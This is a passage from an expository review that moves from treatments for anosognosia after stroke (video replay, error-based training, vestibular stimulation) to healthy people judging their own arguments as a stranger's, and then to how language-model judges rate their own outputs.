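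LM's case appeared to show that a film could produce a more lasting change. *Knowing and not knowing* (Allum, Whittaker and Green, 2025) complicates this conclusion with the case of DT, a man in his fifties who had persistent anosognosia after a large bleed in the right side of his brain. Several video sessions had effects as dramatic as those in the earlier cases, but his denial then returned.

ED remembered the session but lost some of the conclusion she had drawn from it. The day after her second film, her unawareness score had risen from 1 to 5, yet she could describe gaining the insight and how she had felt about it. Poor memory, an obvious explanation for such relapses, better fits the patients whom Marcel and colleagues tested, who noticed their failures and soon forgot them.

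Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou offer an explanation, which they call speculative, in which the brain weighs new evidence against existing beliefs. A person who has walked for 80 years very strongly expects to be able to walk. One film is little evidence by comparison, so the old belief returns, and only repeated evidence gradually weakens it. This fits ED's scores, which fell, partly rebounded and fell again. It fits LM's immediate and lasting change less well, unless her belief was already weak when she saw the film.

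### Learning from attempts that fail

In another kind of self-confrontation, which uses no recording, the patient attempts an everyday action that the paralysis makes impossible and judges the attempt as it goes wrong. D'Imperio and colleagues tested this with eight paralysed patients with anosognosia and eight without it. The 20 actions needed both hands or the whole body. Half were risky, such as cutting one's nails with scissors, and half were harmless, such as drawing a line with a ruler. Staff stopped every attempt before the patient could get hurt.

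The patients said whether they could do each action, and how well on a scale up to ten, in an interview beforehand, just before trying, during the attempt, and after failing. Those with anosognosia judged their abilities more realistically while they were trying, especially when the action was dangerous. Patients with damage in the frontal and temporal areas benefited less from the attempts, so how well the remedy works may depend on where the stroke occurred.

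This result does not fit easily with the motor-prediction account. If an expected sensation masks the failure, patients should be least able to recognize it when asked during the attempt. One possible explanation is that these actions provided evidence from outside the body. A patient who tries to lift a tray with both hands can see one side stay down, even if the paralysed arm seems to be moving. The patients may also have had milder unawareness than LM, since two of the eight had mentioned some difficulty with movement in their first interview, although they did not connect it with the paralysis. Either way, not every patient needs to be offline to recognize the failure.

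D'Imperio and colleagues took their ratings around each attempt, so their results show only a momentary change. In 2015, Moro and colleagues tried to develop a treatment from this kind of change. Four patients, all well past the early stage after a right-hemisphere stroke, attempted actions, failed, and analysed what had gone wrong. Their awareness improved. They had denied their paralysis for so long that unaided recovery is a less likely explanation, but the study was a pilot with no comparison group.

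Kim and colleagues write that error-based training "consistently demonstrated" a progressive recovery of awareness, and Gainotti repeats the conclusion in his 2026 editorial. But only one of the nine studies in the review, the pilot by Moro and colleagues, used this training, so "consistently" refers to four patients.

### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for video replay also comes from four patients.

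| Patient | Films | Straight after a film | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM, soon after her stroke | One | Acknowledged the paralysis | Still aware after four weeks |
| ED, 15 to 57 days after her stroke | Five | Improved every time | Partial relapses, then aware at 82 days |
| FG, 89 days after his stroke | One of himself, one of another patient | Improved in part | Continued to improve for 24 days |
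| DT, persistent denial | Several | Improved dramatically | Denial returned |

All four patients improved soon after watching themselves, which is encouraging because direct demonstration often fails in this condition. But researchers are more likely to publish a dramatic recovery than a failed attempt, so these four published cases are weak evidence of how often the method works. Besharati expects it to be unsuitable for some patients, including those with severe memory problems or neglect so severe that they can't see one side of the screen.

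Kim and colleagues searched for studies up to March 2025 and found no randomised trial of any treatment for the condition. The closest thing to a group study of self-confrontation is the experiment by D'Imperio and colleagues, which measured brief changes rather than recovery.

The video cases also had no blinding. ED's examiner, who had built up a relationship with her, showed her the film, discussed it with her, and interviewed her straight away. An examiner who hopes for improvement may score an ambiguous answer generously, and a patient may want to agree with somebody kind. To deal with both problems, a trial could randomly assign patients to a film of their failed attempt or to an equally long conversation with the same examiner. Someone who did not know which they had received could then interview them. Repeating the interview a month later would show whether the film's effect outlasts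 the recovery that happens anyway.

### The distress that insight can bring

After her second film, ED began to cry. When the examiner asked why, she said, "I feel sad because I can't move it." After a later film she asked what she would do if she could not get out of her chair. At the next assessment she remembered the sessions and became increasingly upset, so the examiner stopped confronting her and waited two weeks before showing another film. Nobody repeated ED's mood questionnaire, so the evidence about her mood comes from these conversations. FG's score on a depression questionnaire rose only from 5 to 8.

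The films may also work partly because they are upsetting, whatever their viewpoint or timing. In another of Besharati's experiments, 11 patients with anosognosia became more aware of their paralysis after the researchers induced a negative emotion unrelated to their illness, but not after a positive one. But ED cried after she had begun to acknowledge her paralysis, which suggests that her sadness was mainly a result of the insight. A sad film about something unrelated would be a useful control.

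Besharati (2014), in *Another perspective on anosognosia*, calls emotional support an integral part of the treatment and says that video replay "is not always a stand-alone intervention". Before each of ED's sessions, the examiner showed her a still frame, warned her that the film might upset her, and asked whether she wanted to go on. Besharati also advises against starting the replays soon after first meeting a patient.

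Leaving patients unaware also carries risks. They may refuse therapy or try to stand on a leg that cannot hold them. They also tend to stay in hospital longer and are less likely to live independently afterwards. FG's first remark after watching his film was "We have to work hard". When the examiner asked what he meant, he said he was talking about his rehabilitation.

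## Vestibular stimulation and the temporary return of awareness

In caloric vestibular stimulation, an examiner runs cold water into the patient's ear and asks again about the paralyzed arm. Some patients who denied the paralysis a few minutes earlier then admit it, but the denial usually returns within hours. Unlike video replay, the procedure gives patients no new evidence about their paralysis, and unlike third-person questioning, it doesn't have them judge the paralysis from another position.

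### What the water does

The inner ear contains semicircular canals, small loops of fluid that detect turns of the head. When the head turns, the fluid lags behind and bends tiny hairs, and nerves carry the signal to the brain. Water in the outer ear can produce the same signal while the head is still. Bottini, Gandola and colleagues (2013) explain in *Caloric vestibular stimulation* that the water changes the temperature in the canals and starts convection currents. Cooled fluid is denser and sinks, so it bends the hairs as a real turn would. The eyes then repeatedly drift slowly towards the cooled ear and jump back, a pattern called nystagmus. Healthy people usually feel that they are spinning.

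Holé, Reilly and colleagues (2020), in *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect*, describe a typical procedure. The patient lies down with the head tilted about 30 degrees forward, which brings one of the inner ear's canals upright so that its fluid can circulate. The examiner runs 60 ml of water at 20°C into the left ear for 30 seconds. This triggers eye movements that last about three minutes and show the examiner that the stimulation has worked. The patient wears special glasses that prevent them from fixing their gaze, which would hide these movements.

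The effect depends on the ear and the water temperature. Cold water in the left ear and warm water in the right ear both make the eyes drift left, and both tend to reduce neglect of the left side. Warm water in the left ear or cold water in the right makes the eyes drift right and tends to make neglect worse. Researchers usually use cold water in the left ear.

The stimulation activates several areas on the side of the brain opposite the stimulated ear, including the insula, according to *The Management of Poststroke Thalamic Pain* (2022). *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation as a Treatment for Conversion Disorder* (2014) reports that it also activates areas that process touch and dampens activity in visual areas. Cold water in the left ear therefore acts mainly on the right hemisphere, in and around the regions where strokes most often cause anosognosia. It can help only if some of the tissue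 there still works.

### The first patients

In 1985, Rubens used vestibular stimulation on patients with neglect. Two years later, Cappa and colleagues reported that anosognosia could also recede during the stimulation.

In 1991, Bisiach, Rusconi and Vallar tried vestibular stimulation on a woman in her eighties with somatoparaphrenia. Shreeve (1995), in *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body*, describes how she insisted that her left arm belonged to her mother, who had left it in the bed when she went home from hospital. After cold water was put in her left ear, she said the arm was her own. Bisiach repeated the procedure several times, and the effect lasted between 15 seconds and two hours. Each time it wore off, she again said the arm was her mother's. Mirrors have also restored a patient's sense of owning an arm for as long as the patient looked, but the water worked without giving her a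 new view of her arm.

These relapses make the stimulation a poor treatment, but they strengthen the evidence that it has an effect. A patient who was recovering unaided, or who had learned which answer the examiner wanted, would have no reason to go back to the delusion after every trial.

In 1992, Rode and colleagues described a patient with neglect whose somatoparaphrenia partly cleared after vestibular stimulation with water. The patient's paralysis also lessened, which complicates any interview about movement because the correct answer to "Can you move your arm?" may have changed. An examiner should therefore test the arm's strength again before scoring the patient's answer.

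### What Mrs. M. remembered

The best-known case is Mrs. M., as Shreeve calls her, a 76-year-old patient of the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran. She had had a stroke several days earlier and said that she could use both hands. When Ramachandran asked why she had not pointed with her left hand, she answered that she had not wanted to. A few minutes later she said that the hand in her lap was her son's.

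After cold water in the left ear, Mrs. M. said that the arm was her own and that it was paralysed. When asked how long it had been paralysed, she correctly answered several days. She did not know that she had ever denied it. When the effect wore off several hours later, she denied the paralysis again and did not remember having admitted it.

Her answer that the arm had been paralysed for several days suggests that her brain had been recording the paralysis all along. But she knew that she was in hospital, so once she noticed that her arm did not move, she could have guessed that it had been that way since she arrived. Her forgetting may also have an ordinary explanation. People often reconstruct what they said earlier from what they believe now, and a woman who is sure that her arm works would expect to have said so.

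Ramachandran had already tested for hidden knowledge in another way, reported in *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome* (1995). He offered patients who were unaware of their paralysis a choice between a one-handed task, such as stacking blocks, and a two-handed task, such as tying a bow, with a bigger prize for the two-handed one. They chose the two-handed task on 17 of 18 trials and did not get frustrated or learn from failing. Two paralysed patients who had neglect but acknowledged their paralysis always chose the one-handed task. Ramachandran concluded that the unaware patients had no tacit knowledge of the paralysis. If the water did uncover knowledge in Mrs. M., that knowledge had not been available to guide choices like these.

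### Scores before and after the water

Later reports used the 0 to 3 scale, on which 3 means the patient never acknowledges the paralysis. Ronchi and colleagues described GB, an ambidextrous patient with a large left-hemisphere stroke and a paralysed right side, in *Remission of anosognosia for right hemiplegia and neglect after caloric vestibular stimulation* (2013). According to Simioni and colleagues, GB's score fell from 3 to 0, and the improvement lasted two days. GB's neglect also improved, but the other deficits, including problems with language and skilled movement, did not change.

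Holé and colleagues studied eight patients with right-hemisphere strokes and neglect. Three of them, whose strokes had occurred three to five weeks earlier, also had anosognosia. One scored 3 and could not understand why nobody helped him to get up and walk. When the doctor asked whether he could move his left hand, he seized it with his right and shook it vigorously. Another scored 3 and denied any difficulty on his left side. The third scored 2 and admitted only under insistent questioning that her arm did not move well, adding that she was not left-handed anyway.

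All three patients scored 0 after the stimulation, meaning that they mentioned the paralysis without prompting. This is easier to do when a doctor has asked about it a few minutes before, so the fall from 2 to 0 is less impressive than the falls from 3. The examiners also knew that each patient had just received the treatment.

In *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces Pain and Somatoparaphrenia*, Spitoni, Pireddu and colleagues (2016) followed the time course more closely. Their patient, SF, was a 57-year-old woman with constant severe pain after two left-hemisphere strokes. She did not deny her disability, but she had delusions about the shape of her body. She believed that her right arm was attached to her hip, that her right leg reached up to her neck, and that her teeth sometimes travelled to her foot. At times she also suspected that her right arm was no longer hers.

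The researchers put 30 ml of water at 4°C into SF's left ear for a minute. Her pain fell within five minutes, and the delusions had eased markedly by 30 minutes. The improvement was stable at one hour, began to fade after three and was gone after five. The same pattern appeared when they repeated the procedure 15 days later.

| Patient | Before the water | After the water | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
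| Bisiach's patient | Arm belonged to her mother | Arm was her own | 15 seconds to 2 hours |
| Mrs. M. | Denied the paralysis, hand was her son's | Acknowledged the paralysis and the hand | Several hours |
| GB | Score of 3 | Score of 0 | 2 days |
| Three patients of Holé and colleagues | Scores of 3, 3 and 2 | Scores of 0 | Not followed; about 15 minutes expected |
| SF | Delusions about the shape of her body | Delusions much reduced | Fading after 3 hours, gone after 5 |

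Nobody has explained why the effect lasts seconds in one session and days in another. The patients had strokes in different parts of the brain and at different times before testing, and the researchers used different amounts and temperatures of water.

### A shift of attention

One explanation is that the water makes patients' eyes drift left, their attention follows, and they notice the arm on the neglected side. This would explain why the direction of the drift matters and why warm water in the same ear has the opposite effect.

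Eye movements cannot be the whole mechanism, because stimulation also helps with deficits that do not involve looking. In *Temporary Remission of Left Hemianesthesia after Vestibular Stimulation* (1990), three patients with neglect temporarily regained feeling on the left side of the body, and Bottini and colleagues note that such recovery also occurs in blindfolded patients. SF's eye movements and dizziness lasted only about three minutes, but her symptoms improved most half an hour later.

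Attention can shift without the eyes moving, so these results don't rule out the possibility that the stimulation works by drawing attention to the left. Bottini and colleagues argue against that explanation too. In 2005, their group found that cold water in the left ear could restore feeling on the right side of patients with left-hemisphere damage, which a leftward shift of attention should not do. In healthy people, one experiment found that attention shifted after vestibular stimulation and another found no shift.

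Successfully shifting patients' attention might not be enough to restore their awareness of paralysis, since some still deny it when the paralysed limb is held on their right side.

### A corrected map of the body

Another explanation is that the stimulation restores the brain's representation of the body. To locate a touch, the brain must relate a map of the skin to a sense of where the body lies in space. After a right-hemisphere stroke, that sense may be skewed to the right. Vallar, Bottini and colleagues (1993) suggested that the stimulation brings it back into line with the map. They found that patients with right-hemisphere damage partly regained feeling on the left whether or not they had visual neglect, which is hard to explain if the stimulation works only by reducing neglect.

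Holé and colleagues favour a similar account, and their test results support it. All three of their unaware patients had the worst possible score for personal neglect, the failure to attend to one's own body. Three other patients acknowledged that their arm was completely paralysed, and none of them had personal neglect, although all three neglected the space around them. With only six patients, this is no more than a hint that the denial is linked more to the body than to the left side of space.

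A corrected body map explains somatoparaphrenia better than anosognosia, because a patient can know where an arm is and whose it is without knowing that it is paralysed. The return of feeling could explain how patients become aware of the paralysis, since on the motor-prediction account a clearer signal from the arm might make a failed movement noticeable. The case of GB counts against this, because GB became aware of the paralysis although the loss of feeling, like the other deficits, did not improve.

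### Arousal, discomfort and an "anomaly detector"

There is fairly strong evidence that cold water in the ear does not improve neglect simply by waking patients up. In 2002, Rode and colleagues put cold water into both ears at once, which should be at least as rousing as putting it into one, and found no improvement in visual neglect. Bottini and colleagues take this null result as support for a specific vestibular effect. The result does count against arousal, but it does not favour the body map over attention as an explanation, since opposite shifts of attention would also cancel out.

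Holé and colleagues found further evidence when they gave their eight patients two minutes to picture a map of France and name the towns they could "see" on it. Before the stimulation, the patients named a median of 0.5 towns on the left and 13 on the right. Afterwards, they named 7 on the left and 8 on the right. The total did not change significantly, whereas greater alertness should have increased the number on both sides. The patients also still started on the right side of the imagined map, which a simple pull of the eyes to the left would not produce.

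The procedure might also work because it is unpleasant, since a negative emotion was enough to improve awareness in Besharati's experiment. But none of Holé's patients reported dizziness or nausea, and all three who had been unaware improved. Cold water in the right ear would be a good control for discomfort because it should be just as unpleasant but stimulate the brain in the opposite direction.

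Ramachandran proposed that the left hemisphere keeps a person's beliefs stable by ignoring or explaining away facts that don't fit, while an "anomaly detector" in the right hemisphere forces a revision when the conflict becomes too great. In his account, a right-hemisphere stroke disables the detector, and cold water briefly revives it. This would explain why Mrs. M. had an excuse for every failure. It would also predict that patients misjudge much more than their paralysis, but the unaware patients whom Marcel and colleagues tested did not generally overestimate their other abilities. If such a detector exists, it probably handles beliefs about the body separately.

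### Neglect and awareness can recover separately

The water often relieves neglect and anosognosia together, but anosognosia can persist when neglect improves. *Good recovery in visual scanning in a patient with persistent anosognosia* (1992) describes a patient, NG, who practised searching the neglected left side with the help of moving patterns that draw the eyes that way. NG learned to scan about as well as other patients with neglect but still had anosognosia, which suggests that neglect was not its cause.

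FG showed the opposite pattern. His awareness improved after his film, but his neglect did not. The two cases suggest that neglect and anosognosia are separate problems that often occur together, perhaps because a right-hemisphere stroke can damage both systems at once.

Neither patient received vestibular stimulation, so their cases do not show how the water restores awareness. To find out, researchers would need to test both neglect and awareness repeatedly as the effect wears off. If the denial returned while the patient could still search the left side normally, better attention could not have restored awareness. If neglect and denial returned at the same time in many patients, the attention account would look much stronger.

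### Controls and electrical stimulation

Holé and colleagues acknowledge that they had no placebo condition. SF's case came closer to a controlled experiment, partly by accident. Two trial runs with water at body temperature, which creates no convection in the inner ear, had no effect. Ice water in her right ear also had no effect, and an examination then showed that mucus had blocked that ear. For the sessions that worked, 39 observers who did not know the purpose of the videos rated her movement and speech as better after the stimulation. She rated her pain and delusions herself.

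The best controlled evidence concerns pain. McGeoch and colleagues (2008) compared caloric stimulation with a placebo in nine patients with post-stroke pain, who did not know which treatment they were getting. Pain fell significantly overall, but Spitoni and colleagues count only four of the nine as improved. The response rate for anosognosia could be similar, and single-case reports would not show it.

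A blinded trial with water is difficult because patients can feel cold water, and often the spinning too. Galvanic vestibular stimulation avoids this by passing a weak electric current between electrodes behind the ears. Schmidt, Utz and colleagues (2013), in *Now You Feel both*, set the current just below the level at which each patient felt tingling, so patients could not tell real stimulation from a sham. They treated six patients with tactile extinction, who can feel a touch on the left hand alone but miss it when both hands are touched at once. Performance improved with real stimulation but not with the sham, and the benefit remained at a follow-up an average of 84 days later. Six similar patients who took the same tests untreated did not improve.

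The current helped whichever way it flowed, whereas the water's effect on neglect depends on which way the eyes drift, so the two may work differently. Extinction is also a much milder problem than denying that one is paralysed. But the method would suit a trial in anosognosia, because an examiner could repeat the interview with the current on and off without examiner or patient knowing which was which.

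### Awareness without a reason to keep it

Vestibular stimulation shows that some patients already have the information they need to recognise their paralysis. Mrs. M. answered the same question differently because the stimulation had changed the state of her brain. Her arm lay in her lap as before, and nobody had shown her a film or told her what to conclude. The closest equivalent in a language model is activation steering, in which an experimenter alters the model's internal signals without changing the text.

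The water also leaves the patient with nothing to refer back to. FG could still cite his film while claiming that he could lift his leg, and ED remembered her insight after she relapsed, but Mrs. M. did not remember hers. Showing a film while the water is working might combine the benefits of both, since the patient would see the evidence when they could accept it. It is uncertain whether their insight would last once denial returned, because Mrs. M. lost hers after accepting the truth for several hours.

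## Healthy people judging their own reasoning as someone else's

Researchers tested all the remedies described so far on people with brain damage. But healthy people also seem to see faults more easily in others than in themselves, so the third-person advantage may not depend on brain damage. In 2016, psychologists showed people their own arguments as if a stranger had written them. Of those who did not notice that the argument was their own, more than half rejected it.

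### Better detection and harsher judgement

People who find more faults in a stranger's work than in their own may be better at detecting errors there, or may just be harsher. Suppose a reader checks ten arguments, five sound and five flawed. She rejects two flawed arguments and one sound one when she thinks they are her own, but four flawed and three sound when she thinks they are a stranger's. She catches more flaws only because she rejects more arguments of both kinds. If she had rejected four flawed arguments and still only one sound one, she would have become better at telling them apart.

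A remedy for unawareness of one's own errors must make people better at detecting them. An experiment can show this improvement only if participants judge good work as well as bad.

### Rejecting one's own argument

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues gave 237 people in the United States five short logic problems online. The participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote down their reasons. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant. They could then change their answer.

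The fourth problem misled participants about which answer they had given. Suppose that the right answer was B and a participant called Anna had chosen D. She read on the screen that she had chosen B and that somebody else had chosen D, with the reasons she had typed a few minutes earlier shown as that person's. If Anna stayed with B, she rejected her own argument. If she had originally chosen B, she read that she had chosen the most common wrong answer and that the other person had chosen B.

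The method comes from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their answers. In a 2012 study, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed people's answers to moral questions. More than half of the participants missed a switch, and they often gave detailed arguments for the opposite of their original opinion.

Trouche and colleagues told participants afterwards that an argument presented as a stranger's had been their own. 53% said they had noticed, but only 32% of these could identify the problem involved. The main analysis excluded everyone who said they had noticed, so the remaining 108 people probably did believe their own argument was a stranger's, and 56% of them rejected it.

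A second experiment, with 174 people, added a first step in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer. They then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds. The same trick followed. 46% said they had noticed it, and 58% of the other 86 rejected their own argument.

| What the participants did | When their answer was wrong | When their answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: rejected their own argument as a stranger's | 66% (42 of 64) | 41% (18 of 44) |
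| Experiment 2: rejected their own argument as a stranger's | 69% (34 of 49) | 43% (16 of 37) |
| Experiment 2: changed their quick answer while writing the argument | 20% | 24% |

In both experiments, participants were about 25 percentage points more likely to reject their own argument when it supported a wrong answer than when it supported a right one. The odds of rejection were 2.7 times as high in the first experiment and 2.9 times as high in the second. Writing the argument had not helped the same people tell right answers from wrong ones, so it is unlikely that they improved simply because they saw the problem again.

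When their own reasoning was presented as someone else's, 18 people in the first experiment gave up a right answer, but 42 replaced a wrong answer with the right one. The number of correct answers therefore rose from 44 to 68 out of 108. In the second experiment, it rose from 37 to 55 out of 86.

### Authorship or disagreement

People who had solved the problem were more likely to notice the trick, so the analysis left out many of the better reasoners. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine article about the experiments, suggests that those who missed it may not have been paying much attention. Complete inattention would not explain why they rejected more bad arguments than good ones. Still, the result applies only to people who fail to recognise an argument they wrote a few minutes before.

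A more serious difficulty is that the trick also made Anna believe she had given a different answer, so she disagreed with the argument as well as thinking that a stranger had written it. Research on belief bias shows that people check an argument less carefully when they agree with its conclusion, even if someone else wrote it. Trouche and colleagues explain their results partly in this way. Perhaps the participants became more critical because they disagreed with the argument, and the stranger's name mattered only because it made the disagreement believable.

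Two other findings support this explanation. On the four problems without a trick, participants saw their real answer beside an argument for a different one, and their answers improved there too, so they did not need to mistake their own work for someone else's. Mercier and Sperber (2019) also describe an experiment in which people evaluated equally strong arguments attributed to either highly trusted or highly distrusted sources. The source did not seem to affect their evaluations, although no argument was attributed to the participants themselves.

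A further experiment could separate the effects of authorship and disagreement by presenting people's own arguments as a stranger's while truthfully reminding them of the answers they gave. If they still found more of the flaws, authorship would matter even without disagreement. No other group appears to have directly replicated the 2016 experiments.

### Loyalty to whatever is labelled one's own

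Presenting people's own reasoning as someone else's can also simply make them judge it more harshly. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. Participants then saw another person's estimate for each country, without any argument, and could revise their own. On average, they moved 23% of the way towards the other person's estimate.

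For one country, the researchers replaced the participant's earlier estimate with an arbitrary number and presented the real estimate as the other person's. Someone who had said 75, for example, would see 67 as her own answer and 75 as advice. Participants who did not notice the swap moved only 39% of the way towards the advice, to about 70 in this example, so they gave more weight to the arbitrary number than to their own estimate.

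Three further experiments, which controlled for participants having seen only one of the two numbers before, found shifts of between 22% and 29%. In one of them, participants still favoured the number labelled as theirs even though they had to answer as quickly as possible, which left them little time to think of reasons for it.

This loyalty probably also contributed to the 2016 results. It could explain why more than 40% of participants rejected their own good arguments, but not, by itself, why they rejected bad arguments more often, because someone who goes only by the label would treat good and bad arguments alike.

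### Seeing bias in other people

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) varied whom their questions were about, as third-person framing does. They described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students, including the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. The students rated on a scale from 1 to 9 how much they and the average American showed each bias. They gave themselves an average of 5.3 and the average American 6.8. When another class compared themselves with their classmates, the gap was 0.8 points instead of 1.4. Travellers at San Francisco airport also rated themselves as less biased than their fellow travellers.

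*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) also reports that people, including children, often think they are less susceptible to bias than others.

The students rated themselves as no less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a project will take. Pronin and colleagues argue that people notice these failings in themselves, either at the time or when the deadline passes, whereas a biased judgement feels accurate.

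Telling people about a bias did not make most of them see it in themselves. In a second study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves as better than the average student on traits such as dependability and selfishness. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way, and only 19 accepted that they had done so. The other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest. Some of them may have been right, but if about half of the 91 students really were better than average, at least 14 of the 60 were wrong.

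A third study gave 20 pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence and assigned them high or low scores at random. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score considered the test more valid than the one with the low score did. The members of these pairs then rated from 1 to 7 how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. The average rating was 4.3 for their partner and 3.6 for themselves. A second question, about "self-protective" tendencies, showed a smaller gap that was not statistically reliable.

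These students were often right to suspect their partners of bias, since the scores were assigned at random and the opinions followed the scores. But their partners had always received the opposite score and usually held the opposite opinion. The study had no unbiased partners and none who agreed with the student, so it cannot show whether students detect bias in others or merely suspect people who disagree with them. Pronin and colleagues describe people as often "overzealous" in finding bias in their peers. So the evidence that people overlook their own biases is stronger than the evidence that they judge other people's accurately.

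### Proofreading one's own writing

Proofreading has clearer right answers than ratings of bias, because a misspelled word is wrong whoever wrote it. Many people believe that writers miss mistakes in their own text that they would catch in someone else's. A writer who knows what comes next may read the word she expects instead of the one on the page. In *The generation effect in reading and proofreading*, Daneman and Stainton (1993) tested this belief with a realistic writing task and asked how familiarity with a text affects proofreading.

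A later attempt to find the effect, *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* (2022), recorded readers' eye movements in two experiments. In the first, people were no worse at finding errors in their own writing than in other people's. In the second, participants studied their own text until it was overfamiliar, and a disadvantage appeared, but it was weak and not statistically significant. A small disadvantage may exist, but these experiments do not establish one.

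In such experiments, the familiarity of the text changes along with its author. If familiarity hides the errors, putting the text aside until the writer has partly forgotten it should help, and putting a stranger's name on it will do little. Neither remedy will reveal every error. For example, a writer who believes that "accommodate" has one "m" will miss the mistake in anyone's text.

### Reasoning about a friend's problem

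Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, studied problems that have no correct answer. In their first experiment, 104 students imagined that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had been unfaithful. They then answered questions about how much more they would need to know, whether to seek a compromise, and how the other people involved saw the situation, and they listed ways it might develop. Grossmann and Kross combined the answers into a score for wise reasoning. Students who imagined their friend's situation scored about one standard deviation higher.

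The next two experiments also changed the viewpoint, but only through wording. Some participants thought about the problem using "I" and "me", and others used their own name and "he" or "she". Both groups considered their own problem, so the third-person version is closer to seeing oneself from outside than to judging another person. The second experiment used the infidelity story again. The third used a betrayal by a friend or relative and recruited adults aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80.

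| Experiment | Participants | Advantage when the problem was someone else's | Advantage of third-person wording for one's own problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 25% | Not tested |
| 2 | 120 | 12% | 6% |
| 3 | 469 | 5% | 1.5% |

The percentages are estimates of how much of the variation in scores each change explained. Both effects appeared every time the researchers tested for them but were much smaller in the largest experiment. Older adults did no better than younger ones on their own problems, and third-person wording helped both groups about equally.

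Grossmann and Kross conclude that taking a distant view of oneself "eliminates" the difference between reasoning about oneself and about others. Their pooled estimate of the remaining difference was small (0.15 standard deviations), but its margin of error ran from -0.98 to 1.28, a range that includes a large difference. In the third experiment, third-person wording also improved reasoning about other people's problems about as much as reasoning about one's own, so it may help people think about upsetting events in general, whether their own or someone else's.

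Participants scored higher for expressing doubt and a willingness to compromise, so a person who sensibly decides to leave an unfaithful partner could get a low score. The score does not measure whether anybody detected an error. Distance did not make the participants harsher, because a higher score partly reflects more interest in other people's points of view.

### What the healthy results mean for patients

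The experiment with disguised arguments is the best evidence that a third-person advantage can occur without brain damage, although disagreement may account for much of that advantage. But the healthy participants missed a different kind of error from the patients. A flawed argument can seem sound to the person making it, whereas a healthy person whose arm suddenly stopped moving would notice at once. Pronin's students readily admitted to procrastinating because they could see themselves doing it. A stroke may make an obvious failure as hard to notice in oneself as a bias normally is, so that the patient needs help to notice what other people would notice on their own.

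The physiotherapist experiment does not separate detection from harshness, because all the actions that the patients rated needed a paralysed limb. A patient who merely thought of physiotherapists as strict would also have seemed more accurate when answering for a physiotherapist. Adding one-handed actions, as Marcel and colleagues did, would show whether patients lowered only the ratings that were too high.

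## How language models rate their own text

Healthy people judged an argument differently when they believed that a stranger had written it. A similar question arises when developers use the same language model to write answers and to grade them. Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good outputs of others. A judge with this tendency might overlook mistakes in its own work, and might catch more of them if the work were presented as someone else's. But the tendency is hard to measure, because a judge that usually chooses its own answers may write better ones, and a judge that chooses its own bad answers may be guessing.

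### Why a judge's choices mix bias with quality

In a common kind of test, the judge reads a question and two answers, one of them its own, and replies with the letter of the better answer, A or B. The experimenter records the probability that the judge gives to each letter as its next token. Many judges favour whichever answer comes first, so the experimenter swaps the answers, repeats the comparison and averages the results. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on every pair in both orders, and the judges changed their choice in 55% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

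Even after this precaution, the share of comparisons that a judge awards to itself mixes bias with quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, describe the mixture with a formula:

probability of choosing one's own answer = σ(d + b)

Here d is the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and the other one, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A judge chooses its own answers 73% of the time if it is unbiased and they are better by d = 1, but also if they are no better and its bias is b = 1, so we can't tell from the raw percentage whether the answers are better or the judge is biased.

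Chen and colleagues therefore had three other models vote on the same pairs and subtracted their result from the judge's. In one test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The three outside models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself, even though comparing it with Llama alone would suggest mild self-preference. The outside vote is an imperfect standard, because it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 sampled pairs.

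Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, removed the quality difference by comparing only answers that two strong models had scored almost equally. In one pair, both answers advised cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their scores differed by about a tenth of a point out of ten. The researchers measured how often a judge chose its own answer, compared with a baseline from pairs that did not include its answers. They excluded judges that could not identify the better answer when the difference was obvious, since a judge that guesses can look impartial. Among the 20 models they studied, the more capable ones were not reliably fairer.

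### Recognition and familiarity

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarises two early explanations of why models prefer their own text. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found, using summaries of news articles, that models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. Later that year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri attributed self-preference to familiarity. They argued that judges favour text with low perplexity, and that a judge's own text tends to have low perplexity. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues add that the judges in Wataoka's study rated low-perplexity answers more highly than human evaluators did.

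Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a particular model. If a text has N tokens, and the model gives them the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each in the light of the tokens before it, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

This is the same as multiplying the probabilities, dividing 1 by the product and taking the Nth root. In the invented example below, each word is one token.

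| Text | Probabilities of the four words | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soak it in vinegar | 0.25, 0.5, 0.8, 0.625 | 0.0625 | 2 |
| Steep it in vinegar | 0.016, 0.5, 0.8, 0.625 | 0.004 | About 4 |

The two sentences give the same advice, but a single less expected word doubles the perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model, because the model tends to pick tokens it has given high probabilities.

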